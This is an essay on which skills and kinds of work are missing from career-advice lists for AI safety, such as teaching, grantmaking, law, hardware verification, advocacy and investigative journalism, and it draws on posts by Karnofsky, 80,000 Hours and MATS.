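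Karnofsky agreed that people can deliberately develop these skills, but objected that they mostly come later in a career. It's not obvious that they have to. The graduate at the logistics company might be negotiating with haulage firms in her first year, and junior buyers and union caseworkers negotiate for a living. The commenter also suggested that beginners could judge their progress by whether they get along well with two groups who can't have a good conversation with each other. It takes much longer to become senior enough to negotiate for a government, but the same is true of political work, which is on the list.

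Another commenter proposed education and training, an aptitude with three parts. Teachers need to know how to teach, which includes breaking a subject into manageable pieces and measuring whether students are learning. They also need to know the subject, and to run a course smoothly within its budget. The commenter suggested four levels of progress:

1. People respond well when you explain something informally, for example over dinner.
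2. They respond well when you lead a discussion.
3. They respond well when you teach a workshop.
4. They respond well when you teach and run a course or lecture series with more than 50 participants, in which case you are probably on track.

All four levels depend on positive feedback, which students may also give to an entertaining teacher who teaches them little. Testing students before and after the course would be a better check. Another reader thought the aptitude was worth adding and suggested that it could also be used in schools.

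Training has since become a large part of AI safety. When 80,000 Hours asked heads of organisations how people should prepare for a job, they most often recommended courses from BlueDot, which teaches newcomers about AI safety, followed by various fellowships. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* covers fellowships, career guidance and university groups as one kind of career. Somebody has to design and teach these programmes, but none of the lists treats teaching as a separate ability.

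A third commenter noticed that Karnofsky's advice for entrepreneurs said little about building a company to make money and give it away. Open Philanthropy, and much of effective altruism, existed only because a few people had become very rich by building companies and had given money away. Karnofsky replied that he had mentioned ordinary start-ups as a way to learn, but conceded he should have been clearer about their other benefits. He added a remark about philanthropy to the post but did not add a separate aptitude.

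The commenter was right about how much rich founders can matter. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once the two companies go public. In 2017, donors gave AI safety about $9 million. But funders say they don't have enough staff to give away the money they already have. Someone who starts a company now may have nothing to donate for ten years, so leaving this route off a list is probably easier to defend in 2026 than in 2021.

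### Work inside broader categories

Karnofsky put grantmaking under research, because grantmakers have to work out which projects deserve money. 80,000 Hours has a career review of grantmaking, but its skills page has no entry for it and the job board has no tag for it.

Muehlhauser (2026) argued for more grantmakers in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, Karnofsky's former employer. He wrote that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people than planned, and in May 2026 it extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

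It expected to give about $1 billion to AI work in 2026. If each grantmaker handled $30 million to $100 million, that would take 10 to 33 of them, including those it already had. 80,000 Hours thinks the whole field will need dozens more. These jobs may be extremely valuable, but there are too few to justify a separate entry on a list with a very large readership.

One commenter had heard that grantmakers needed at least six years' experience. He complained that appeals like this lead thousands of people to apply for jobs they have no chance of getting. Muehlhauser replied that only some jobs required that much experience, such as those for senior staff or experts on China or information security. He named four generalists his team had hired early in their careers who had directed a lot of money within 18 months. Another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

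Ollie Rodriguez, a former grantmaker, told readers that "grantmaking is more like a skill than a path". Much of that skill seems to be judging people and their plans. 80,000 Hours considers it a good sign if someone has hired people who went on to do very well, or has introduced people who then worked well together. A recruiter at an ordinary company can practise this from the start, so it would suit Karnofsky's list, but neither his list nor 80,000 Hours' includes it. The evidence of a shortage comes largely from Coefficient Giving, which is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the review's writer.

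Legal work appears under organisation building on both general lists. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, only 44 postings in three years had the legal tag, about 15 a year. Zurek concluded that the field probably doesn't need to attract more people from law.

In October 2026, however, 80,000 Hours advertised for its first senior in-house lawyer. It had nearly doubled in size since mid-2025, and some of its most ambitious plans depended on legal questions it couldn't answer quickly, such as how much policy work a British charity can do. Several other AI safety organisations were recruiting through the same application form, so one advert could lead to several hires. An organisation may need only one lawyer, but everyone else's work can be held up until it finds one. Fifteen adverts a year are a poor reason for a student to start law school, but they don't show that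 people who are already good lawyers aren't needed.

80,000 Hours gives AI hardware as an example of expertise in a top problem and lists it as a specialist skill in its career guide, but Karnofsky's 2021 list doesn't mention it. Hardware expertise can help check whether countries are keeping an agreement to pause the training of more advanced AI. Tom Milton runs Amodo Design, a British hardware lab that is testing a way to do this. Its system repeats a data centre's work on a separate server and checks whether the AI model that the two sides agreed on can account for all the network traffic. Unexplained traffic could mean that someone is secretly training a new model.

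Milton told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers in the world work on this kind of verification. If America and China made a deal next month, he said, they would have to enforce it by shutting down data centres. He has an obvious interest in drawing attention to the work, and the small number could also mean that few employers will pay for more engineers. But the hardware takes a long time to design, test and manufacture, so engineers who wait for a deal would probably be too late. The negotiators in the 2050 thought experiment might need such tools before either side would sign. 80,000 Hours nevertheless removed engineering from its skills page.

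Other kinds of work appear on some lists and not others.

| Work | Where it appears | Evidence of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Under organisation building; also a job-board tag | 43 postings; 80,000 Hours says organisations almost always delegate payroll and taxes to staff or outside consultants |
| Forecasting | Karnofsky's 2023 list of jobs; in 2021, only a way to practise research | No tag, but employers want managers who can reason about probabilities |
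| Regional expertise | 80,000 Hours' skill sets | Employers struggle to find Mandarin speakers |
| Production engineering at AI companies | The 2025 MATS update, but not as a type | Companies mostly use their own engineers, so adverts would understate it |
| Supervising researchers | MATS's Amplifier type; a career review by 80,000 Hours | Employers told MATS that they were short of senior supervisors |
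| Directing AI agents | 80,000 Hours' career guide | No tag, but employers told MATS that they expected to need it more |

Some employers look for European citizenship, which doesn't belong on a list of abilities because people can't get better at it with practice. It still matters when choosing between jobs, and a European reader might never learn of this advantage from such a list.

### Campaigners and investigators

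Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that holding these companies to account is an underrated career. He wants investigators to uncover misconduct, experts to explain the facts to journalists and politicians, and organisers to get the public's attention. He also wants more employees to object openly. He thinks the companies can be influenced because many of their staff want to do the right thing, and because they need to look ethical to compete for talent.

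*Advocacy to shape the trajectory of AI* (Beard, 2026), written for 80,000 Hours, reviews a similar range of work, from lobbying to grassroots movements. It gives the example of an organising director at a nonprofit, who recruits volunteers, plans protests and sets up local chapters. A government affairs lead at the same nonprofit would instead spend years getting to know congressional staff and agency officials.

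PauseAI, a campaign group, argues that good policy proposals aren't enough because politicians have no voters demanding action on the most extreme risks from AI. A member of the European Parliament told the group she agreed but couldn't act without public support.

Karnofsky's 2021 list covers parts of this work, such as the community building and public communication that an organising director does. But he judges community builders by whether people attend regularly and a few seem likely to devote their careers to the cause, while a protest may need 5,000 people who turn up once and go back to their normal jobs. His political aptitude is for people who rise within an institution by following its rules, whereas campaigners usually put pressure on it from outside. His 2023 list of jobs does include political campaigns.

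Investigative journalists would count as communicators, whom Karnofsky describes as conveying ideas that are already well founded. That description leaves out much of their job, which is finding out what organisations want to hide. They need to read company accounts, recognise fake documents and persuade frightened employees to talk. Someone could be very good at all this and still need an editor to make the story readable.

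It is hard to tell how many more of these people the field could use. PauseAI says it has run on about $600,000 in total since it started in 2023. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a job writing and editing accessible journalism at Epoch AI, a research organisation, for $150,000 to $180,000 a year. PauseAI's funding would pay that salary for at most about four years. A group with so little money can't advertise many jobs, however useful more staff would be. Wiblin calls the record of outside pressure impressive for how little effort has gone into it, but that is his judgement rather than a measurement.

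80,000 Hours' skills page has no entry for this work, but not for lack of interest. The organisation has tagged 55 items on its website "advocacy", and another version of its topic archive shows 26 tagged "journalism". Only seven items have the tag for specialists in emerging global powers, yet the skills page has an entry for those specialists.

### Abilities that come later

Karnofsky prefers abilities that people can try early, which helps explain why he has no separate entry for grantmaking or supervising researchers. 80,000 Hours also addresses its skills page to people early in their careers. Leaving these jobs out seems reasonable in advice for a 22-year-old, who can't practise running a research team until she knows something about research. She can start with an ability on the list and move into grantmaking or supervision later.

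The rule is less useful to older readers. 80,000 Hours advises them to look first for ways to use their existing skills. It gives the example of Isabelle Boemeke, a fashion model who created a social media character called Isodope to promote nuclear power. It also warns against looking too narrowly. A banker who wants to do more good may search only for banking jobs with a social impact, although her experience could be useful in organisation building or policy. The list mainly helps her notice abilities she already has.

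She may also have the ability but struggle to show it to employers. According to 80,000 Hours, employers want senior managers who have shown good judgement about AI safety strategy, but there are few ways to show it from outside the field. Employers often find candidates through trusted referrals and at conferences, which are hard to fit around a demanding job and a family. Many organisations have responded by promoting their own junior staff.

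Employers disagree about how much a newcomer needs to know. Several told 80,000 Hours that someone with one to three years of relevant experience could learn enough for work other than technical research from a BlueDot course or a fellowship. According to the 2026 career review, senior managers need much deeper knowledge. An adviser writing for 80,000 Hours thinks everyone should begin with a couple of dozen hours of reading or listening, which takes about seven weeks at half an hour a day.

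No list has a separate entry for knowledge of AI safety, though 80,000 Hours' "expertise relevant to a top problem" could include it. A hospital manager with twenty years' experience already has the organisational skills a list might recommend, and knowledge of AI safety may be the only thing missing from her application.

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* starts instead from a person's position, in particular whether she works at a leading AI company, holds political or public influence, or has professional skills or connections that could affect how people build or use AI. Its examples of professional fields include law, finance and education. This is probably a better starting point for a head teacher or a senior civil servant, who may be able to do more with her existing influence than as a beginner in another field.

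### Readers, employers and age

MATS has no type for lawyers or campaigners because it trains researchers, and such a type wouldn't help it choose whom to train. 80,000 Hours has a much broader purpose, but it says it has left out many useful skills for lack of space or because they are less common among its readers. The second reason is partly circular, since a website with little advice for teachers will probably attract few of them. Leaving out skills for that reason is a weakness if the field needs people whom 80,000 Hours doesn't already reach.

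Like the MATS interviews, adverts can't measure demand from organisations that don't exist yet. Muehlhauser told 80,000 Hours that most of the institutions needed for advanced AI don't exist. For example, he wants organisations that would investigate AI incidents, as a public body does for plane crashes.

People who could start such organisations are hard to find. Coefficient Giving has drawn up dozens of ideas for new organisations and offers founders $200,000 to $2 million before they have any results. Max Nadeau, who works on its technical AI safety team, told 80,000 Hours about the search for founders, who need to be able to run an organisation and explain convincingly how their work would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Karnofsky gave entrepreneurs their own entry in 2021, which a list based only on existing vacancies would probably not have done.

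Zurek's advice about lawyers goes too far because it uses a count of vacancies to measure everything the field needs. Such a count can reasonably leave out jobs nobody has advertised.

Some kinds of work are missing because they are new. Karnofsky could hardly have listed directing AI agents in 2021. But in June 2025, Todd's main practical advice was already to learn to use AI to solve real problems, and more than a year later the skills page still had no entry for it. Karnofsky shouldn't be expected to keep revising an old forum post, but the skills page should be more current because it recommends skills to today's beginners.

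Newer needs, such as production engineering, don't always warrant a new entry. Wiblin now tells staff at AI companies that there is less and less need for them to help with purely commercial work. An engineer who makes a model refuse dangerous requests may still be doing valuable safety work, but the same skills can also be used to make the model better at selling products. Listing production engineering wouldn't tell readers which of these jobs to take.

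The list-makers admit that their lists are incomplete. 80,000 Hours tells readers to seriously consider any useful skill they have found that suits them, even if it isn't on the list. But there is good reason to keep the lists short. O*NET's 239 descriptors cover almost any job, but nobody could try them all. Even with Karnofsky's nine aptitudes, a 22-year-old who tested each for a year would be 31 by the end.

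A new entry is therefore most useful when it would change a beginner's first job or how she judges her progress. An entry for finance would change little, since anyone who wants to be an accountant can already find out how to become one. An entry for investigation would change more, because Karnofsky suggests public relations as one way to start as a communicator, and a future investigator who took that advice could spend three years learning to deflect reporters instead of learning to investigate.
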